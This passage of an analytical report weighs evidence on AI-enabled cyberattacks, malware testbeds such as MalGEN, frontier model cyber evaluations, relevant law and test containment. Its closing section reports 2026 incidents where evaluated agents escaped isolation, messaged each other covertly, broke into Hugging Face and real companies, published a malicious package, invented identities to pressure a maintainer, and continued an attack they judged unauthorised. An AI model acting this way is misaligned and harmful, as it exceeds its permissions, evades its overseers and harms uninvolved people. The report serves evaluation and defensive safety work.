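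Two investigations of another open-source framework give more detail. In the first, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that the attackers gained access to or took data from 10 of them, and that Unit 42 believes one person or a small team ran all the operations. The operator often typed little more than a target and a one-line goal. But one task included access details that somebody must have collected beforehand, so the automation did not always start from scratch.

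Google counts this framework among its multi-agent examples, but the account of Unit 42's findings describes a model that reviews what it knows, takes one action, records the result and repeats. That is closer to a single agent in a loop than to a planner with specialist agents. A reviewer who reads that "multi-agent frameworks" are succeeding in the field should check how the particular framework divides its work, because some of the success may come from the loop rather than the division of labour.

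Amazon investigated the second case, an attack on universities in East Asia. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes how the agents failed for most of a day, trying one approach for about 16 hours and another for more than six. They then found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging application and were writing files to the server about 11 minutes after they began exploring the application. The operator had supplied a list of addresses and a goal, and later stepped in for one session to direct the agents to other machines on a second university's network. The agents' persistence is as interesting as the discovery, because a person might have given up during those hours, whereas the agents cost little to leave running.

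Other campaigns have been less successful. IT Brew reports that in one, which combined autonomous and manual methods, Unit 42 could confirm only three successes among more than 460 targets. That is about 0.7%, compared with roughly half in the operations against 19 organisations. It would be unwise to quote either rate alone, but the two aren't comparable as measures of AI ability, because the attackers chose their targets differently and the investigators may have missed some successes.

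### Twelve of 405 samples

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) takes a different approach and starts from files instead of attackers. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples connected with AI and searched its customers' records for them. Only 12 had appeared on production endpoints, the computers that people actually work on:

12 / 405 ≈ 3.0%

The samples came from Unit 42's analysis service, VirusTotal and published research. The criteria were deliberately broad. A sample qualified if AI was part of how it worked, how it reached the victim or merely how it presented itself, so ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in its filename could count. Most of the files that never reached a customer were researchers' demonstrations, samples that companies used to test their defences, or ordinary malware with AI branding.

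The 12 that did reach customers are just as mixed.

| Malware | Files | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several researchers believe a language model wrote part of it |
| Fake recipe-finding application | 1 | Unit 42 classes it as a fake AI application |
| Oyster backdoor | 1 | Unit 42 says attackers write such delivery code with AI, but gives no specific evidence for this file |
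| Rhadamanthys data stealer | 1 | Earlier reports placed it in a chain of infection that used AI |
| File posing as part of a security product | 1 | It arrived alongside AI-branded lures |

Unit 42 reports seven FunkSec variants in its text but lists eight samples, and only eight brings the total to 12. FunkSec is the only family for which the study gives a reason to think that AI wrote the malware itself. Unit 42 also treats seven builds in six days as a sign of AI assistance, but this is weak evidence because programmers routinely build a program several times a day.

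The study helps correct the common mistake of treating the number of AI-linked samples in public collections as a measure of attacks. Unit 42 could find no victims for most of those files, and research projects also add to such collections. If MalGEN's 977 programs were added to the 405 and none had reached a customer, the share that reached customers would fall from 12 / 405, or about 3%, to 12 / 1,382, or about 0.9%, without any change in attackers' behaviour.

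The 3% figure depends on how many demonstrations researchers happened to upload, so it is not the chance that AI-written malware reaches a victim. It also counts files rather than the harm they do. The fake recipe application was one file in 405, yet it turned up at more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 identified each sample by a fingerprint of its exact contents, so a slightly altered copy would not have matched, which matters if AI makes new variants easy to produce.

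The study's dates limit it even more. Unit 42 published it in August 2026, but the endpoint records run only from December 2024 to June 2025. They end before VoidLink's development began and more than a year before the break-ins of August and September 2026, so the study is not evidence that those cases are rare.

Unit 42 reports that its products raised alerts for all 12 samples and concludes that existing defences catch AI-enabled malware. However, a high detection rate is to be expected because somebody had already identified these samples as malware. Unit 42 also sells the products it is assessing. Its narrower observation, that none of these files required a new method of detection, is better supported.

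More recent figures from Sophos are broadly consistent with this. Between July 2025 and June 2026, its staff labelled 86 customer incidents as involving AI. A review confirmed only 34 of the labels, and nearly all of those incidents involved fake versions of well-known AI products. Because these are real incidents rather than files in a collection, they are better evidence of what ordinary customers encounter. But they too include only the cases in which somebody noticed the AI.

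### Which attackers investigators see

Investigators could describe several of the cases in detail because the attackers had made mistakes. VoidLink's developer left a directory open, Google found an exposed server, and Amazon came across a control panel that anyone could enter. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) calls its case unusual because the attacker left the development framework on a device that Sophos could examine. Without such a mistake, an investigator often has only the finished program. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), AI's part in making a program is often invisible by then.

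A small calculation shows how far this can distort the picture. Suppose 100 skilled attackers and 1,000 novices use AI to write malware, and investigators learn of the AI in 2% of the skilled attackers' cases and 20% of the novices'. They will see

100 × 0.02 = 2 skilled attackers

1,000 × 0.20 = 200 novices

In a hypothetical example, skilled attackers make up 9% of all attackers but only 1% of the visible cases. The direction of that gap fits what investigators report. In its review of early 2026, Check Point Research (2026) says that most of the observable evidence comes from criminal forums, where efforts remain relatively unsophisticated, and that more capable attackers leave far fewer traces there.

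Selection can also exaggerate the problem. Security companies choose which cases to publish, and a novel attack by AI agents attracts more attention than routine password theft. AI-assisted projects may also be easier to recognise once they leak, because models tend to write thorough documentation with dates, as the model used for VoidLink did. The published cases are therefore reliable evidence that certain things have happened, but a poor basis for estimating how often. An ethics board should be wary of applications that cite a few famous cases as proof of a widespread threat, or the 3% as proof that there is nothing to worry about.

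### Gains for experts and for novices

VoidLink's developer combined AI with deep security knowledge. A beginner using the same model would probably not have got the same result.

Consider a harmless backup system that takes an experienced programmer 30 weeks, of which 24 go on writing code and six on design and testing. If agents reduce the writing to one week, the project takes seven weeks:

30 / 7 ≈ 4.3

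The programmer finishes the project about four times as fast, although the coding itself is 24 times as fast. Even instant coding could not make the project more than five times as fast, because the six weeks of design and testing remain. An expert therefore gains mostly time, and the work that still needs a person limits that gain.

A novice who can't do those six weeks' work gains little from fast coding alone. The agents may produce a backup system that loses files, and the novice won't notice. But if the agents also do enough of the design and testing that one novice in ten ends up with a working system, those novices can do something they couldn't do before. A ratio of speeds can't measure that gain, because there is no earlier finishing time to compare with.

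MalGEN has no human participants, so it does not measure how much the models would help an expert or a novice. Its executable rate is a poor guide to what an expert could achieve with the same models, because an expert could correct a bad plan or recognise a broken program. The rate may also be a poor guide to what a novice could achieve, since a novice could at least run the result and ask for another attempt. An uplift study would need both experts and novices, and would have to report completion rates as well as times.

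The field evidence on expert attackers comes mainly from VoidLink and the Sophos case. The evidence on novices is mixed. Check Point names FunkSec as an example of AI-generated malware from inexperienced attackers, and variants of it reached working computers, though Unit 42's products recognised every one. Google expects automation to help groups that value volume and speed, such as ransomware operators, because a small loss of precision matters little to them. It also thinks less expert attackers can now obtain offensive capabilities more easily. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that state-backed groups keep an advantage in long, targeted operations while the barriers fall for ordinary criminals. These informed opinions are consistent with each other, but nobody has tested them by comparing attackers with and without AI.

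### Speed, scale, quality and new capability

The field evidence best supports the claim that AI makes attacks faster. Besides VoidLink's week of development, ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a case from Google in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud resource, then plan, build and carry out a campaign to steal login details in under six hours. Several companies with different data agree that attackers now work faster, but how much faster is unknown because no case includes a measurement of how long the same work takes without AI.

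The evidence that AI increases the scale of attacks is nearly as good. Attacking 19 organisations within two weeks would be a heavy load for one person working by hand, and Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the volume and coverage of exploitation but not its complexity. Agents can also multiply failed attacks, as happened in the campaign with more than 460 targets, so the number of organisations breached is more informative for a policy official than the number attacked.

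Claims about quality have weaker support. VoidLink is one well-documented example of good engineering, but its developer apparently could judge good engineering. In the Sophos case, the claimed successes were unsupported. In October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits for two newly repaired flaws appeared online and did not work. According to Help Net Security, Google's analysts blamed language models for such claims, and defenders had to check each one. The laboratory studies also give reason to expect plenty of code that looks right but fails.

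New capability, meaning attacks that people could not have carried out before, has the least support. The agents in Amazon's case found a flaw that nobody had reported, which suggests they can do more than repeat known attacks, but it was a familiar kind that human specialists find regularly. Google's figures on previously unknown flaws are suggestive at most. Attackers exploited 22 such flaws in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025, but it is unclear from a single month's count how many of those attacks involved AI.

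Attacks seen in the field show very little about what dividing the work adds. VoidLink had a divided plan, the Sophos attacker had agents with roles, and the framework used against the 19 organisations apparently had neither a fixed plan nor fixed roles, yet all three produced something. A study such as MalGEN therefore can't cite these cases as evidence that its division of labour makes attackers more capable.

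## Deciding whether a testbed is justified

The usual reasons for building malware testbeds can all be true without justifying a particular testbed, because experiments that leave no malware behind can meet most of the same needs. One reason is that detectors need samples that are new to them. Another is that developers need evidence of what a model can do before they release it, and a test that draws out too little of the model's ability gives false reassurance. The third is that attackers can build their own pipelines, and some have, so a researcher who holds back may protect nobody.

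### Finding a gap and closing it

Saha and Shukla present MalGEN as a way to strengthen defences, but their experiments only identify a gap in detection. They tested their classifiers, without retraining them, on the generated programs. This is the right way to measure how a detector handles unfamiliar programs, but it does not improve the detector.

The MalGEN study could have shown an improvement by retraining the classifiers on programs from some of the 120 objectives and testing them on programs from the others. It would also have needed to repeat the test on harmless programs. Suppose a detector catches 60 of 100 unfamiliar malicious programs before retraining and 80 afterwards, while its false alarms on harmless programs rise from 1% to 3%. In a company that uses 5,000 harmless programs, that means 150 false alarms instead of 50, and the staff may start to ignore them. A test on recent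 malware from real attacks would be the most informative, because a retrained detector may only have learned to recognise MalGEN's output, which is all in Python and comes from the same builder.

Some security research does end with a repair. Over two weeks, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used several AI models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. The comparison is a little unfair to MalGEN, because a system's owner can quickly correct a wrong setting, but no single repair closes a gap in detection. Still, a team that promises better defences should at least say who will use the results and for what.

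Researchers can also test a detector on unfamiliar samples more safely by training it on malware collected before a certain date and testing it on families that first appeared later. Those samples come from real attackers, and nobody has to create new malware. This method can't show how a detector would handle a kind of malware that nobody has collected yet, and that limitation is the best argument for generating some.

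Even then, a team may need far fewer files than MalGEN produced. To estimate the share that goes undetected to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs about

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

independent samples. With 977, the margin shrinks to about 3 points, but 96 validated files would be better evidence of a gap than 977 unvalidated ones.

### How a test result changes a release

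The need for evidence before a release is a stronger argument for dangerous tests, because there a result can change what happens next. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's own set of rules for capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives its two conditions for a "Critical" rating in cybersecurity, and a model that meets either of them qualifies:

- It can find flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working zero-day exploits for them, at all levels of severity, without human intervention. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.
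- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for a coming model, Astra. On 1 September it gave Astra the rating, which no earlier model had received from it, and it released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

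Between the first warning and the release, OpenAI strengthened its protections against malicious users and against the model taking harmful actions nobody asked for. It delayed parts of Astra's development, added monitoring that can stop a task, and restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The Critical rating changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it. OpenAI both wrote the rules and judged whether its safeguards were good enough, so outsiders have to take part of that decision on trust.

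Part of the evidence for the rating was Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the part of a web browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, warns that the model may have seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with another that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

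OpenAI's experts then had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to contribute ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and withheld the products' names.

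Whether this meets the first condition depends on how one reads "many". The system card describes two successful attacks by Astra on hardened targets in these expert-led tests. Irregular, an outside company that also tested the model, found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges with real software and hardware rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for Astra, but neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges. A strict reader could have withheld the rating on this evidence. OpenAI's decision is still reasonable, because a rating that is too high causes delay and inconvenience, whereas one that is too low could put a dangerous tool in public hands without enough protection.

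None of this required a collection of malware, but it did require working exploits for real products, which can be just as dangerous until the makers fix the flaws. Researchers can at least report a browser flaw to the browser's maker, and the exploit loses most of its value once users have installed the fix, whereas there is no comparable remedy for a stock of malicious programs.

### Why evaluators try to get the most out of a model

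The system card calls OpenAI's results a lower bound, because a better scaffold, longer runs or further training might reveal more capability. A success shows that a model can do something under the test conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers used a poor scaffold or stopped too early.

The number of attempts alone can determine whether a test detects a capability. When AISI first tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a team that made only three attempts would have had a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing no success, and might have reported that the model couldn't complete the attack.

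OpenAI's experts gave Astra up to 64 subagents, additional agents that take on parts of the work. They didn't compare this arrangement with a single agent, but that comparison matters much less for a release decision than for a claim about multi-agent pipelines. If users can run 64 agents, the developer needs to know what 64 agents can do, whatever the cause of their success. A malware study whose stated purpose is to inform release decisions should therefore test models that are about to be released. MalGEN used small open models that had long been available to anyone.

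Refusals can hide a capability, just as a weak scaffold can. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions and an expert baseline of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.33%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 54, or 90%. The scoring of 16 refusals therefore determined whether the model was above or below the baseline. The true figure is probably in between, since the model would have got some of those 16 wrong, but the unadjusted score alone would have been falsely reassuring.

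This is why evaluators switch safeguards off, or use a version of the model that its developer has trained not to refuse. These tests measure how much harm the safeguards have to prevent and what someone who got past them could do, whereas tests with the safeguards on measure what an ordinary user can obtain. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to defeat the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Nobody can judge whether the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse is acceptable without knowing what the model could do with those requests.

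Strong elicitation depends on how the agent is set up, so the target can be artificial. Evaluators can give a model its best scaffold, a large budget and no safeguards, then run it on an isolated network built only for the test and score it on whether it retrieves a secret value they placed there. The experiment doesn't need to produce a finished malicious program, but the agent may write attack tools along the way. Some of those might work elsewhere, so the team still has to control and delete them.

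### The UK's simulated attacks

AISI, which is part of the British government's technology department, has built a series of such networks, known as cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Partial scores are useful because researchers can see progress before any model finishes the whole attack.

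Results on this range soon improved. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it in 2 of 10 attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. With ten attempts each, even the rise from 3 to 6 could be due to chance. The newer Mythos also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

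Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has stronger protections, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards off, solved it in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts.

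| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the times. The "just over five hours" in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) is probably GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74%, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

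The result is harder to apply to a real company. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, though they still had no login details. The network had automated defences but no security staff to respond, no real users and no cloud services, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about the models' abilities, which more money or a better scaffold could improve, but the models might do worse against a real network, where they would start from a worse position and somebody might notice them.

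Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, makes a similar distinction. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or could evade a capable security team, but he still uses it to urge organisations to strengthen their defences.

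Zero Energy sets a high standard for judging a malware testbed. It produced evidence about the strongest available models that a national security agency could act on, and its final measure was the recovery of an administrator's stored password from an invented company. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and a model solved it on first use. A university team can't easily match that effort, although it can build a much smaller range for a narrower question.

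### Safer substitutes

No substitute covers everything that a malware testbed might measure.

| Substitute | What it can measure | What it can't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | Whether an agent can combine many steps to reach a goal | How it would fare against real staff and a real organisation's untidy systems |
| Capture-the-flag task | One skill, with a clear result | Whether the agent can combine skills over a long attack |
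| Harmless stand-in | Whether a pipeline can plan, write and join a program of similar complexity | How detectors respond to malicious code, or whether the model would refuse to write it |
| Existing malware | How well a detector handles real attacks, including recent ones | What an AI system can produce |

In a capture-the-flag task, the agent has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. These tasks are easy to repeat and score. AISI has 95 narrow tasks of this general kind at four levels of difficulty. The tasks become less useful as models improve. OpenAI retired its own set before the Astra release because scores were near the maximum and could no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. A high score can also overstate how well a model can carry out a full attack. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks but completed the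 full network attack in only 30% of attempts.

A harmless stand-in replaces the damaging effect with one that researchers can observe safely. A program might add a mark to invented files in a test folder instead of locking a user's documents. This substitution barely affects a test of whether dividing the work among agents helps, but in a test of an antivirus engine it may remove the behaviour that the engine should recognise.

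Researchers can replace the surroundings instead of the effect. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a language model generated every response Astra received, so none of Astra's actions were real. AISI tested whether Astra would attack systems it had no permission to touch, and found that it did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such a test works well for studying what a model attempts, but it can't establish that an attack would have worked, because the simulating model may report that a flawed attack succeeded.

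With these substitutes, fairly few questions still require new malware. The clearest is whether detectors handle AI-written malware differently from human-written malware. Even a team studying this needs only a limited number of malicious programs, and it has no reason to make any until its pipeline has worked on harmless ones.

### Marginal risk

The argument that attackers can build pipelines themselves is about marginal risk, the risk that a project adds to what already exists. Defensive benefit needs the same treatment. For a proposed testbed,

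added benefit = defence with the testbed − defence with the best safer alternative

added misuse = misuse with the testbed − misuse without it

The project has a case if its added benefit is larger than its added risk. Nobody can reliably quantify either, but writing out the comparison exposes two common mistakes. One is counting as added benefit what defenders would have learned from a simulated network, and the other is counting as added risk what attackers could already do.

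The argument that "attackers can do this anyway" is relevant only to the second line, added misuse. If it is completely true, added misuse is zero, but that doesn't create any defensive benefit. It is also never true of all attackers. It is much truer of a developer as skilled as VoidLink's, who needed no academic pipeline, than of someone who has never finished a program.

Suppose a university team wants to publish a pipeline built on small models that run on an ordinary computer, and two antivirus companies have agreed to test their products on its output. Recent malware from real attacks would already give the companies unfamiliar samples, so the generated files are useful only for what they reveal beyond that. For these tests, the companies need the files and perhaps a description of how the team made them, but not the pipeline. Publishing the pipeline would mainly help other academics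 repeat or extend the study, which is a real benefit but a smaller one than "better defences" suggests.

The people most likely to benefit from misusing a testbed are those who know how to test and deliver malware but are slow at writing it. A skilled group gains almost nothing, because it has stronger models and knows how to use them. A complete beginner also gains little, because they can't tell a working program from a broken one or get it to a victim. Some of the people in between may avoid commercial AI services, which can refuse requests and monitor accounts, while a pipeline on their own computer does neither. They could already download the same small models, so the team of agents would add the work of dividing the task and joining the results, which the study claims is valuable.

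The more the pipeline improves what small models can do, the more reason there is to publish it, but the more publication helps attackers. The team can't claim a large improvement to get published if it describes the improvement as negligible to get the work approved.

The small size of the models is only limited reassurance. Saha and Shukla designed MalGEN so that researchers can replace individual components, so someone could later put a stronger model in the same structure. A board should therefore consider what the system could do with the open models likely to exist in a year or two, as well as those in the experiment.

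On these assumptions, the open project isn't justified, because a closed version would keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the misuse. It might have looked acceptable if compared only with doing nothing. It could be justified if, for example, many small defenders needed the pipeline itself and had no other way to test their systems.

Marginal reasoning also does not account for cumulative effects when many teams use it, because each team compares its own project with a world that already contains the earlier ones. If ten published tools each cut the time an attacker needs by 5%, each looks harmless, but together they reduce it to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60% of what it was. An ethics board that sees one application at a time will not notice this. Funders and conferences see many projects, so they are better placed to notice it.

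### Ethics review

The usual starting point for ethics in computer security research is the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It took three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, a founding document of American medical research ethics, and added a fourth.

Respect for persons covers consent and the protection of people affected by the research, including those who never took part. Future victims of a leaked program can't consent, so this principle supports strict limits on what leaves the laboratory. Beneficence means weighing probable benefits against probable harms and reducing the harms where possible, including by choosing a substitute if one would do. Justice concerns who bears the burden. Large companies with good security teams would gain most from a better understanding of new malware, while a small business or a school with old computers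 would suffer most from a leak. The added principle, respect for law and public interest, includes obeying the law and being open about methods and results.

Those principles can conflict when publishing enough detail for others to check the work, as openness requires, may also cause harm that beneficence is meant to prevent. The Menlo Report has no formula for such cases, so a board has to record how it made the choice.

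Formal review can also miss this kind of study. University ethics boards mainly exist to protect human participants, and a pipeline that writes malware has none, so a board may declare the project outside its remit. Researchers shouldn't present that decision as approval, because it only concerns jurisdiction. Saha and Shukla's ethics statement calls for experiments that comply with institutional review standards and prohibits offensive use of MalGEN, but it doesn't name a board that reviewed their own work. The prohibition shows their intentions but can't stop anyone who has obtained a copy from using it offensively.

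Conferences provide another check. Since 2025, USENIX Security, a leading academic conference in the field, has required authors to discuss the ethics of their work and to share their research materials or explain why they can't. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has a research ethics committee that can examine submissions. A testbed team should expect to defend both the experiment and any decision to keep its code private. Reviewers can reject a paper or ask the team to describe safeguards it omits, but they see the paper only after the malware has been created, so they have no say in whether to create it.

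A useful review takes place before generation starts and includes at least one reviewer who understands malware and has no stake in the project. The application should state the defensive question, explain why each substitute for generating malware fails to answer it, set a maximum number of samples, and specify which result would end the project early.

### The law on making and supplying attack tools

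A team's good intentions matter in law as well as in ethics, but how much depends on the country and on whether the team makes a tool or passes it on.

Article 6 of the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) requires member states to criminalise making, selling, obtaining for use, importing or distributing programs designed or adapted primarily to commit the offences in Articles 2 to 5 (illegal access, illegal interception, and interference with data or systems). The person must act intentionally and "without right", and must intend someone to use the program for such an offence. States must also criminalise possession with the same intention, though they may require a minimum number of items.

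The drafters chose the word "primarily" as a compromise. According to the Convention's explanatory report, a rule limited to tools made exclusively for crime would have made offences too hard to prove, and a rule covering every tool a criminal might use would have caught ordinary software. Malware from a testbed is a difficult case because it may be designed entirely as an attack tool even though its makers want to test a defence.

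The second paragraph of Article 6 rules out criminal liability where the purpose is not to commit an offence, as in the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. This protects a genuine testbed well, but the protection depends on the researchers' purpose, not their job title, so a protocol written before the experiment is valuable evidence. The third paragraph lets states opt out of much of the article, and each state writes its own offence, so researchers also have to check national law.

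Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no explicit exception for testing. It creates separate offences that affect researchers differently:

- Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply an article, which includes a program or data, is an offence if the person intends it to be used to commit or assist a computer misuse offence.
- Supplying or offering to supply an article is an offence if the person believes that it is likely to be used in that way.
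- Obtaining an article is an offence if the person intends to use it for such an offence, or means to pass it on for that use.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A researcher who makes malware only to test a detector on an isolated computer lacks the intention that the first offence requires. Publishing it is riskier, because the second offence requires only a belief about what others are likely to do. A paper that offers its pipeline for download while warning that it would be useful to criminals could be evidence of that belief. The Act doesn't define "likely". Crown Prosecution Service guidance tells prosecutors to consider, among other things, whether someone developed the article solely for crime and whether it has wide legitimate use.

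Article 7 of EU Directive 2013/40 is closer to the Budapest text. Member states must criminalise the intentional production, sale, obtaining for use, import or distribution of programs designed or adapted primarily for attacks on information systems, at least in cases that are not minor. The person must act without right and intend the tool to be used for such an attack. The Directive doesn't require states to criminalise mere possession. According to recital 16, the requirement of direct intent is meant to protect people who produce tools for legitimate purposes, such as testing a system's security. The Directive sets only a minimum, so national laws may be stricter.

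Legal changes since 2025 have mostly helped people who look for flaws in existing systems. The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in October 2025 and will take effect after 40 states have ratified it. Its Article 11 largely repeats Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, including the exception for authorised testing. In December 2025, Portugal introduced protection from prosecution for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they meet strict conditions. The protection doesn't cover those who install malware on the systems they examine.

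In the same month, the UK's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was working on a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. A British ethics board should check the proposal's progress and whether it covers section 3A, because a defence for someone who probes a company's website without permission would not protect a team that has published a malware generator.

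## Keeping the test contained

Containment means the technical and organisational limits that keep a test from affecting outside systems. Even a lawful and well-justified testbed needs it, and how much it needs depends on whether the danger comes from the files the models write or from the models' own actions.

MalGEN's models only produced text. A malicious program does nothing until someone runs it, so the main risks were that a file would leave the laboratory or that a running program would reach other computers. An agent with tools can cause harm while it is still working. For example, an agent sorting someone's photographs may delete some before anyone checks its work, whereas an owner given a sorting program can test it on a few copies first.

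In 2026, four organisations disclosed that agents had acted against real people or systems during cyber evaluations. Evaluators often switch off safeguards, so containment has to prevent harm those safeguards might have stopped.

### The accidents of 2026

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately, but they shared an internal service for installing software. They used this service to leave messages for one another, and previously unknown flaws in it gave them a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the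 units that process users' datasets and downloaded four private collections of code. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly looking for ways to fool a check on how they had found their answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

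After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models were working in test environments belonging to the contractor Irregular. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them with access, without Anthropic's knowledge. In the most serious case, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address, and Claude obtained login details and several hundred rows of that company's data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran.

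Meta's case also involved Irregular. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta says that a misconfiguration by the contractor gave one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. Much less is public about this accident. *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta said it would publish more once it had established the facts.

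AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one cyber challenge with seven models. AISI had left the internet open so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are uncertain because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

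The most serious attempt was to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases the outcome had depended on someone being alert. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox that separated it from AISI's other systems, but the sandbox was not meant to protect people on the internet.

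### What to check before a run

A reviewer should ask for evidence of seven measures.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| Written scope | Agents or staff treat everything within reach as part of the test | An action or connection that the scope doesn't allow |
| Separation from outside networks | A program or agent reaches other people's computers | Outgoing traffic |
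| No real credentials or targets | A mistake in the test opens a real system | A test login appears elsewhere, or an invented target has a real address |
| Limits on time and number of agents | Agents keep searching for a way round the task, or pool what they find | A run continues past its limit, or separate runs make contact |
| Logs that the agents can't change | Nobody can reconstruct what happened | Gaps, or two records that disagree |
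| A named person who can stop the run | An alert arrives and the test continues | A slow or failed stop in a rehearsal |
| Independent check of the isolation | The barrier exists only on paper | A test connection gets out |

Both the agents and the staff need to know the scope of a test. AISI had not told its agents to avoid using the internet in this way or deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary. Anthropic thinks clear limits in the prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Still, instructions alone are a weak barrier. One OpenAI agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised and carried on. Whoever monitors the run can also use the scope to decide what should raise an alarm.

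The task itself should be possible within that scope. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

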